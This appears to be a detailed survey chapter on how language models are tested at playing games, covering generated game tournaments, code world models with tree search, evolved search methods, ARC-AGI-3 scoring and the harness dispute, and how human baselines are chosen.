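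The team also had a language model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone and compared the result with the original. When they planted 68 harmful changes to test this method, it caught 66. The method is useful for any generated benchmark because people can't proofread thousands of games. Verma and colleagues had checked 10 of their 126 games by hand and found all 10 correct.

### One deal at a time

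The models in GENSTRAT keep no memory between deals, so the tournament doesn't test whether they learn from experience. In one three-card game, both players know who holds the queen. The other player has the king or the jack, and at equilibrium bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, which calls with the queen every time. Astra lost six chips on each bluff and finished the game with a strength of −0.95. A person would soon have stopped bluffing, but Astra had no record of Llama's earlier calls.

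Knowing the opponent's strategy helped in another experiment, where models played against fixed strategies written as programs. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 got 81% of the way from the worst possible response to the best when it couldn't see the program, and reached the best response when it could.

But it isn't clear that memory would have helped. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the published card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times with the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score. This is one long game, but the result suggests that playing well from a rulebook and improving with practice are separate abilities. Generated games have provided good evidence only for the first.

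Giving the models the rules also removes much of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes 70 games in which players normally have to discover the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them that way and 69 when given a short description of the rules. A result on games with stated rules therefore can't support a claim about games whose rules the player has to discover.

### Judging a game before playing it

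People often decide whether a game is fair or fun just from hearing the rules. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They used 121 variations on tic-tac-toe, most of them new, with changes such as a larger board or a different winning condition for each player. More than 450 people judged the games without playing them, with about 20 people answering each question about each game.

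For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. The table shows how well each group's predictions matched these estimates. R² is the share of the variation in the estimates that the predictions account for, and a prediction counts as correct if it is close enough to identify the right outcome.

| Source of the predictions | R² | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering immediately | 0.31 | 60% |
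| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| Simulated games with random moves | 0.39 | 57% |
| Simulated games with tree search | 0.89 | 91% |

GPT-5 was better than people at predicting perfect play, but o3's judgments were closer to what people said. People misjudge many of these games, so beyond a certain point a model can only become more accurate by disagreeing with them. A tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to score models on accuracy or on agreement with people.

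The question of how fun a game is has no correct answer, so Collins and colleagues could compare the models' judgments only with people's. Reasoning models were generally closer to people's judgments than models that answered immediately, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer. The games are all closely related to tic-tac-toe, so these results may not extend to card games or cooperative games.

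To keep its games fair, GENSTRAT rejects any in which one seat wins too often under random play. But in Collins and colleagues' games, random play was a poor guide to who wins when both players are skilled, so some of GENSTRAT's games may still favor one seat. This doesn't distort its rankings, because every model plays both seats, but a generator that made games for a single match would need to test them with stronger players.

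## Ablation studies: which part of a game-playing system carries over

A language model can play a new game by reading the rules and choosing each move itself, as the models in GENSTRAT did. It can also turn the rules into a computer program and let tree search choose the moves. If a system of this second kind plays many games well, its success could come from the language model, the search or the program. Researchers try to separate these explanations with ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the results change.

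An ablation measures what a part adds when all the others are present, so it can understate the part's importance. Suppose a system wins 70% of its games, 65% without part A, 65% without part B and 20% without either. The two parts do the same job and the system needs at least one of them, but removing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters much.

### Turning rules into a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe a system that prepares for a new game and then plays it in four steps:

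1. It plays five games with random moves and records them.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the recordings. It writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the next position and calculates the payoffs.
3. Software replays the recorded games in this program. If the program gets something wrong, Gemini receives the error message and tries again, up to 500 times.
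4. During play, Monte Carlo tree search simulates 1,000 continuations in the finished program before every move.

The language model isn't used in the last step. For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes a function that guesses what the player can't see, and the search starts each simulation from a new guess. The tests check that a guess fits everything the player has observed, but not whether it is likely.

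Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, five of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games so that Gemini couldn't have seen them in training. Two of the system's opponents serve as ablations. One is Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, which shows how well the same model plays without the program and the search. The other is the same search running on the game's true code, which shows how much errors in Gemini's program weaken the system's play.

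The system matched or outperformed Gemini in nine of the ten games. The table shows results for the five games without hidden information, counting a draw as half a win.

| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Score against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Score against search with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 51% | 0 of 5 | 50% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100% | 3 of 200 | 48.5% |
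| Backgammon | 99.93% | 100% | 200 of 200 | 7.5% |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 91% | 0 of 182 | 62.5% |
| Chess variant (new) | 100% | 100% | 189 of 200 | 52% |

Gemini learned the rules of these games almost perfectly, including the two new ones. But the scores against Gemini exaggerate how much better the search plays. Players got no list of legal moves and forfeited if they attempted an illegal one. All the wins in backgammon and most in the chess variant came from forfeits, so they show only that Gemini had trouble following the rules. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are much better evidence, because Gemini made legal moves there and still lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and the newer models in GENSTRAT almost never gave unusable answers, so the advantage from avoiding illegal moves has probably shrunk.

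The backgammon result in the last column is surprising. Lehrach and colleagues write that the two searches are about equally good in every game, but in their detailed results, Gemini's program lost more than 90% of its backgammon games to the true code. They don't explain this. The program may have the wrong probabilities for the dice, which the tests might miss because they compare positions, rewards and legal moves.

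In another ablation, the team kept the programs but replaced tree search with a small neural network, trained for 10 million steps inside each program. Tree search beat the network in almost every game without hidden information. Against Gemini at Connect Four, the network won 92% of its games when it moved first and 2% when it moved second. Even with an accurate program, the system therefore needs a good way of choosing moves to play well.

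### Gin rummy and the closed deck

In the main test on hidden-information games, the five recordings included the hidden cards, although the players couldn't see them during play. Lehrach and colleagues call this the open-deck condition. It is realistic if, for example, people teach a game by playing a few rounds with their cards face up.

Gin rummy was the clear failure. After all 500 attempts, Gemini's program correctly predicted 78% of the moves in its recordings and 75% of those in new games. Its guesses about hidden cards passed 59% and 54% of the tests, respectively. Gin rummy has a complicated, multi-step scoring phase, which may be hard to reconstruct from a few games. The system still beat Gemini by about 120 points per game, because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the time. Against random moves, the system lost by about 10 points per game, and against search with the true code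 it forfeited 94% of its games. The win over Gemini is one of the nine good results, even though the system could not really play gin rummy.

Hand of War, a new card game, was the only game in which the system lost to Gemini more often than it won. It won 34% of matches and lost 59%, and it did no better against random moves. The program predicted 98% of moves correctly, so the rules were not the main problem. The team had also tried having the system guess only the current hidden cards, instead of the whole history of deals and moves. With this simpler guess and newly written programs of similar accuracy, the system won 61% of its matches against random moves and lost 26%. This indicates that most of the problem was in the guessing function. But in Quadranto, another new game, the simpler guess lowered the system's win rate against Gemini from 83% to 47.5%.

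In the closed-deck condition, the recordings contain only what one player saw, as they would if the system had learned by playing strangers online. The tests therefore cannot compare the program's hidden cards with the real ones. Instead, the guessing function proposes a complete history, the program plays it through, and the result has to match what the player saw. A wrong program could pass by inventing a history that fits, but the stated rules make this harder.

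Under these conditions, the guesses still passed 97% of the tests on new games in Leduc poker, but only 67% in a bargaining game and 10% in gin rummy. Lehrach and colleagues write that the system continued to match or beat Gemini. That is generous for gin rummy, where the system won by 30 points per game in one seat, lost by 64 in the other, and forfeited nearly every game against an opponent that moved at random.

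### A program can pass every test and still lose

Predicting recorded moves correctly does not guarantee good play, because random and skilled players reach different positions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' test. Each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5×5 board, and wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are alive after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins.

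This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, because most of those games end early. Tree-search players reach the move limit much more often, in 27.5% of games in one measurement and 43% in another. A program without the rule can therefore predict a sample of random games perfectly and still mislead the search in the positions that decide real games.

In the main experiment, both players used the same search. The first player scored 49.5% when both had the correct rules and 40.4% when its program lacked the extra rule, a loss of 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7). Even without that rule, the program was right about more than 98% of the positions its search visited.

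Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a rulebook that left out the extra rule. Nine passed the test on random games, and they scored 15.4 points less than players with the true rules. With the complete rulebook, all 20 passed and scored only 2.4 points less.

The expected harm from testing on random games is:

cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N

r is the share of random games in which the rule matters, and N is the number of games in the test. When r is 2.53%, a test of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.36 × 9.1, or about 3.3 points. A test of five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues recorded, would miss it 88% of the time. It takes 117 games to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. Competent players reach the important positions more often, so fewer games are needed when testing on games between them.

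Hidden information can make the problem worse. Aguilar Martín wrote a deliberately wrong function for guessing the hidden state in a game called Beacon. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games but then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the error.

These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such failures happen. In small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found no program that both passed the test and was wrong about the positions the search visited. A check of all 5,478 reachable positions in tic-tac-toe found no error that could affect play.

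The study also shows that the language model contributed by translating written rules into code rather than by inferring rules from play. It programmed the extra rule correctly on the first attempt when given the rule in writing. But it never worked the rule out from 54 real examples of it in action, even after 12 rounds of corrections, and a larger model also failed. These models are from the GPT-5 family, and stronger ones may do better.

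Even the success of translation depends on the model. The smallest model in the study wrote correct programs for Connect Four but failed all five attempts at the 5×5 chess variant, while GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in four of five. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to write such programs. The training helped, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

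### Evolving the search and the knowledge separately

Lehrach and colleagues' search was a standard one. Li and colleagues instead had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, invent new search methods by repeatedly editing code, with a program that tested each version and kept the promising ones. They divided the player into two parts:

- The search code is the same for every game. It decides which continuations to explore, how to combine their results and which move to play.
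- The game knowledge differs from game to game. It suggests promising moves, estimates who is winning and guesses hidden cards.

A mediocre search can look excellent if it has an accurate estimate of who is winning. To prevent this, the team compared each new search with PUCT, the kind of search AlphaZero uses, giving both the same game knowledge. When they tested new game knowledge, they always used PUCT for the search. The process used 50 training games, and the team repeated it five times. Each run tried about 6,400 programs and cost roughly $5,400 in language-model fees.

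The finished search methods then competed with PUCT and 14 other established methods, each with 50 milliseconds per move. The team used AlphaRank to rank the methods within each game. The table shows how often the evolved search ranked above PUCT, averaged over the five runs.

| Set of games | Number of games | Evolved search ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65% |
| Held-out games | 19 | 62% |
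| Games programmed from written rules | 360 | 70% |
| Games with neural networks as the game knowledge | 17 | 53% |

These percentages are shares of games, such as Hex or Hearts, not of matches won. A search that narrowly beat PUCT in 62% of the games would get the same figure as one that beat it by a wide margin in those games.

The result on held-out games is good evidence that the search code transfers, because the code had never run on those games and had no new training. The game knowledge did not transfer. A language model wrote new knowledge for each held-out game from its rules, and all 16 methods used it. The evolved search's advantage also depends on the method it is compared with. It ranked higher than Score-Bounded search, an older method, in only 52% of the held-out games.

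Li and colleagues call the 360 games "procedurally synthesized", but the games are less novel than that may sound, because a language model programmed them from Wikipedia articles about existing games. This is less of a problem than it would be in a test of a language model, since the search code can't draw on Wikipedia. When neural networks supplied the game knowledge, the evolved search had no detectable advantage over PUCT, as the 53% result has a standard error of 8 points.

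The team also tested the parts of the search method from its most consistent run. Its features include exploring more widely when a player has many legal moves or when the game has hidden information. Removing any one of the four main features made the method worse in the games with neural networks but had mixed effects in the others, so no single feature explains why it works across different games.

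### Why the guess about hidden cards backfired

Li and colleagues added the evolved parts one at a time and computed exploitability in three small games after each addition. The table shows the results with 1,000 simulations per move. Lower exploitability is better.

| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT with basic game knowledge | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search with basic game knowledge | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
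| The same, plus evolved move suggestions and estimates | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus the evolved guess about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| Counterfactual regret minimization, 100 rounds | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The evolved search substantially reduced exploitability in both poker games. Adding the evolved guess then made the player easier to exploit in Leduc poker and liar's dice. The guess treats an opponent's moves as evidence about their cards. For example, if the opponents during evolution usually raised with strong hands, the program could do well by assuming that a raise means a strong hand. An opponent who knows this can raise with weak hands and make the program fold.

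Ignoring an opponent's moves is also a mistake, since real opponents reveal something about their cards. The safe approach is to calculate what each move would mean if the opponent played well, as DeepStack and ReBeL do. A guess that suits one group of opponents is a form of narrow mastery, and here it was part of a system designed to be general.

The harm was small on average. Across all the simulation budgets and player versions the team tested, the guess raised exploitability by 0.059 in Leduc poker and 0.021 in liar's dice, and lowered it by 0.008 in Kuhn poker. The larger jump in the table is uncertain because the five runs differed widely. All the search methods remained far more exploitable than the specialized method in the last row.

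### Where the search reaches its limit

Finally, Li and colleagues played their system against specialized programs for ten games. The table shows the system's average scores with 100 to 1,600 simulations per move. The specialized programs ran at their weakest settings, except the bridge program, which has only one setting. The last column shows the system's results against a copy of itself that used the same game knowledge but no search.

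| Game | Score against the specialized engine | Score against its own knowledge without search |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 32–41% | 89–100% |
| Go, 9×9 board | 1–10% | 84–94% |
| Chess | 5–7% | 55–62% |
| Gomoku | 0–4% | 83–92% |
| Go, 13×13 board | 0–2% | 86–94% |
| Checkers | 0–1% | 82–100% |
| Shogi | 0–0.1% | 97–100% |
| Hex | 0% | 57–97% |
| Hearts | 38–43% | 45–51% |
| Bridge | 10–16% | 60–73% |

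Search measurably improved play in every game except Hearts, but the system was more competitive in Hearts than in the board games. Othello was the only board game in which it seriously challenged the engines, and at stronger settings the engines won almost every board game.

More search did not make up for weak knowledge. In chess, the system's score against the engine Stockfish fell from 6.7% with 100 simulations to 4.7% with 1,600. Changing the knowledge made a large difference. In Othello, when the team kept the search but replaced the evolved game knowledge with a small neural network, the score against an Othello engine dropped from 32–41% to 0.5–2.7%. Large neural networks would presumably do much better, as AlphaZero's did, but they need extensive training on each game.

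The system's breadth came from its search code, which works unchanged in hundreds of games, but how well it could play depended on knowledge specific to each game. A developer who reported the number of games from one part and the best level of play from the other would be claiming a combination of breadth and strength that the system does not have.

### Crediting "the model"

Lehrach and colleagues' system usually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing alone. The system combined Gemini with recorded games, automatic tests, up to 500 attempts at each program and a search algorithm that people had designed decades earlier. Summarizing the results as "Gemini 2.5 Pro plays ten games well" would be misleading. An accurate claim would include all of these parts, because someone who used Gemini without them would get much weaker play.

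The model deserves some credit for writing the programs, because translating the rules of an unfamiliar game into correct code is a general ability, and the smaller models often couldn't do it. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model also wrote the search code and the game knowledge. But people decided that the system should use tree search, divided the code into parts, and built the tests that rejected thousands of failed attempts.

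Replacing the model would show how much it contributes to the result. Lehrach and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write all their programs, so their experiment measures what the programs and the search add to Gemini, but not how much Gemini contributes compared with another model. If a much weaker model produced equally good programs, the surrounding software would be mainly responsible for the system's breadth. If a model received only a rulebook and a place to write code, and built a simulator and a search without being told to, it would be fair to credit the model with the whole result.

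## Games with unstated rules: ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, have no written rulebook for a model to turn into a simulator. A player sees a grid of colored cells and a list of available actions, and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new things.

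### How the games work

The Foundation describes the format in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The grid has 64 × 64 cells and 16 possible colors. Each game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

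*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the games. In ls20, the player has to discover that the symbol they carry must match a target, that markers on the board rotate or recolor the symbol, that moving uses up energy, and that each refueling station works only once.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would help as little as possible. They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

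ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for an annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public set.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. People and AI systems received the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

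### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions a system needs. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline, h. If the AI system needs a actions, then:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

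The maximum prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The Foundation's formula applies the limit before squaring and its explanation applies it afterwards, but this matters only on levels where the system beats the baseline.) An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count more:

game score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + n × sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on levels 1 to n, where n is the last level. The game score also can't exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average of the scores for all games.

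Suppose a game has six levels and the baseline is 20 actions on each. A system finishes the first two levels in 20 actions each, the third in 40 and the fourth in 25, then gets stuck on the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so the weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 2.56 = 6.31. Dividing by 21, the sum of the six weights, gives a game score of 30%. A system that finished all six levels but took 40 actions on each would score 25%.

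The score therefore combines how far a system gets with how efficiently it plays. For example, the system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the baseline on 66% of those, but scored 59.4% overall.

To limit costs, the Foundation stops a system that has used five times the baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%. But a system stopped on level 2 of a six-level game also cannot play levels 3 to 6, which carry 86% of the weight, so a slow learner that would have played those levels well could lose much more than 4%.

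### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Official scores use the semi-private games, and the best at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Its review of 160 replays found one common type of failure in which the model correctly noticed what an action did but built a false theory of the whole game around it.

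Seth Karten writes in *Continual Harness* that the record was still only 1.5% on June 30. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

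| Model | Reported | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other rows come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the Foundation's December 4 results.

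### The dispute over memory

The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn.

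Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. They report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

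Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he finds that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The Standard harness is also defensible. The prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can write down whatever it needs to remember. A general system should be able to adapt to this, and every company's model plays under the same conditions. But the score then partly measures how well a model takes notes in a setup its users rarely create, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on this harness is weak evidence that Fable is better at discovering rules.

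The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much memory matters. On the Standard harness, raising its reasoning effort (a setting for how long it thinks) from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6% at these settings. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Because the model had so little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, the condensed record of the game probably explains much of the improvement.

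Public comparisons have often mixed the two setups. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score. The Decoder wrote that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games, while Opus 5's is an official score.

Three questions are easy to confuse in this dispute:

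- What can the model do when it remembers its earlier work?
- Does the system contain knowledge of the test?
- Does success on these games predict success on other unseen games?

The Provider Adapter scores are the best answer to the question about memory, because the games are hidden and the settings are not specific to them. These scores are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can discover the rules of such games. The Standard score measures how well it plays with only its own notes.

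Neither score fully establishes whether the system has knowledge of the test, because the model itself could contain it. The Foundation warns that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of computer-generated lookalikes. It suspects that this happened, perhaps by accident, with the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles. Gemini 3 used those puzzles' numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the numbering. Hiding the games prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but a developer could still train it on similar games.

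### Astra's symbolic notes

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the position and plan moves. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested.

These notes suggest that Astra was building a theory of each game, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often drawn false conclusions from correct observations. The notes don't prove that the notation caused the better play, but an experiment by Zeng and colleagues provides indirect evidence that the form of the notes matters. Their harness, Schema, has a model write its theory of a game as a computer program. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 write its theory in prose instead, its score on the ten longest public games fell from 72.9% to 58.8%.

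In one level of the game CN04, the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors. The model that used prose kept going back over the rules for connecting pieces and took 1,219 actions, while the model that used a program could list the possible arrangements and took 279.

### Harnesses from outside teams

Schema combines this program with three tools. The first replays everything that has happened so far and reports where the program's predictions were wrong. The second searches for a plan inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game. The third carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. Removing any of the three lowered the score on the ten longest games. Removing the third lowered it most, to 52.4%, and 58% of the model's actions then came after its plan had already gone wrong.

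The table shows scores on all 25 public games. The coding harnesses are Claude Code and Codex, commercial products that let a model keep files and run code.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With the official harness, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. They did much better with the coding products, which were not designed for these games. This is good evidence that the models had abilities that didn't show with the official harness. The further improvement with Schema is harder to interpret. As described, Schema contains no rules of particular games, but its method suits games like those in ARC-AGI-3, where the same action in the same position always has the same result. In a game with dice,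 failed predictions would interrupt many good plans.

The earlier announcement *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, deserves less weight. Its score of 98.98% combined results from two models. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 also played it, and the higher score counted.

Other teams have reported similar results. NVIDIA announced a score of 100% with its AVO harness. The model was Claude Opus 5, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95% with the same model. SnipVote and Strands Agents compare these results with the model's score of about 30% without such a harness. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the 30% comes from the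 harder, hidden games, while outside teams can normally test only on the public ones.

The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that ARC Prize doesn't normally verify outside scores on the public games. Anyone can study these games while designing a harness, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people made.

Some harnesses were built around public games. Before launch, the Foundation had researchers develop harnesses using three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. The Foundation concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But TR87 was not one of the three games used for development, so the harness helped on one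 unseen game but not another. It is plausible that the harness would help on some unseen games, because its main feature, which lets the model search its own history with code, is not specific to any game.

NVIDIA and Strands Agents present their systems as general-purpose, and Schema's description is similarly general. Scores on the public games can't show whether the developers' choices happened to suit those games. A run on the semi-private games would be much better evidence.

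### The offline contest

The annual ARC Prize contest tests harnesses on hidden games. Entries run without internet access and on limited hardware, so they can't use the leading commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The lab had also won a trial contest in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry that year was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and explored in search of a winning sequence.

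*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. They don't retrain the model on the test games. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. This score is not directly comparable with the winner's final score, because contestants can see the public leaderboard while they work and choose their best submission.

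Both scores are higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, although the hidden games are different. The scores show that a purpose-built system can handle new games of this kind, but not that a compressed open model is more general than Astra. The contest entries were built for ARC-AGI-3, and their success is partly due to the people who designed their exploration routines and memory.

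The contest also gives some reason to doubt public scores. When ARC Prize announced an earlier prize, it noted that one leading entrant had found checks on the public games to be an unreliable predictor of leaderboard results. The entry's best run had all of its extra components switched off.

### Do the results predict success in other games?

Low scores on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness were a poor predictor of performance in other games. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it had already finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But it played these games with other harnesses, and both games explain many of their rules on screen. FireRed is also old and has many published guides.

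High scores seem to be more informative, at least for other puzzles about hidden rules. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, which also hide their rules. With a basic harness and maximum effort, it won 19 (90%). In earlier tests by the benchmark's creators, the strongest model won 71.4%. Astra therefore stands out on both benchmarks, but newer models are usually better at most things, so this can't show that ARC-AGI-3 measures a specific skill.

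Results on DiG-bench are also good evidence that Schema works outside ARC-AGI-3, though only on puzzles. With Schema, Astra won all 21 games at maximum effort. At medium effort it won 19 games and lost 34 lives, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost with the basic harness.

ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow format, with fixed mechanics, fixed goals and no randomness. Its games are also single-player, so they don't test bluffing, negotiation or cooperation. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

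MazeBench is similar to the ARC-AGI-3 games but larger and much harder. Its 3D world has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect, and players have to work out how its lifts, springs and other mechanisms behave. Jonathan Pappas, one of its two creators, is also listed as an ARC-AGI-3 game developer. GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems with Schema in 36 hours. At 20,673 actions, it had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. The top 50 human players have a median of 29 gems, after an average of 37 hours of play. Astra, which scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, therefore did better with Schema than most of these players, but it still left two thirds of the gems uncollected.

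## Comparison with human players given the same time and practice

In MazeBench, GPT-6 Astra beat the median of the top 50 human players, who presumably collected more gems than most people would have. Whether a system plays "at human level" depends on the human baseline, which is the human score that testers use as a standard. Testers need to state the baseline's population, amount of practice, time limit and interface, because changing any of them can reverse the result.

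### Which people, and under what conditions

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) compared several models with one experienced player of Earthborne Rangers, a card game with 21 objectives to complete. The player had completed 20. Epoch AI guessed that new players would complete between 0 and 8 on their first try, and expected the models to beat many of them. Whether the models reached human level therefore depends on which humans they are compared with, since they were far below the experienced player but probably better than many beginners. Similarly, Atari programs no longer looked superhuman when researchers compared them with world record holders.

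How testers recruit players also matters. *DiG-bench* recruited people through personal networks, professors and puzzle-solving communities, and used the results only to confirm that people can beat the games. This limited use was sensible because keen puzzle solvers' results can't show how a typical person would do.

The amount of practice can decide who wins. Suppose a model scores 40 on its first attempt and 45 on its tenth, while people average 10 on their first and 80 on their tenth. The model wins if the test allows one attempt but loses if it allows ten. Testers can also only match practice at the new game, not earlier experience. An adult has decades of life and other games to draw on, while a language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read. Nobody knows how to make these equal.

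The same time can mean the same playing time or the same time on the clock. If a game pauses while a model thinks, the model gets the same playing time as a person but much more thinking time. The interface can also put the model at a disadvantage. In a driving game, a person sees 60 frames a second, and a model that gets only one might crash however well it uses what it sees.

### A hundred rebuilt store games

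AI GameStore, the platform that Ying and colleagues presented in February 2026, compares models with ordinary players on many games. The team started with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept 100 popular, well-rated games that suit a few minutes of play and need little specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game, and a team member played it and asked for corrections, over an average of 4.7 rounds.

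Rebuilding the games avoids copyright problems and gives every game keyboard controls, a score and a pause function. It also reduces contamination, because guides to the original games don't cover the new levels. In a check of ten games, 25 people rated how similar the mechanics were to those of the original, and the average was 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games.

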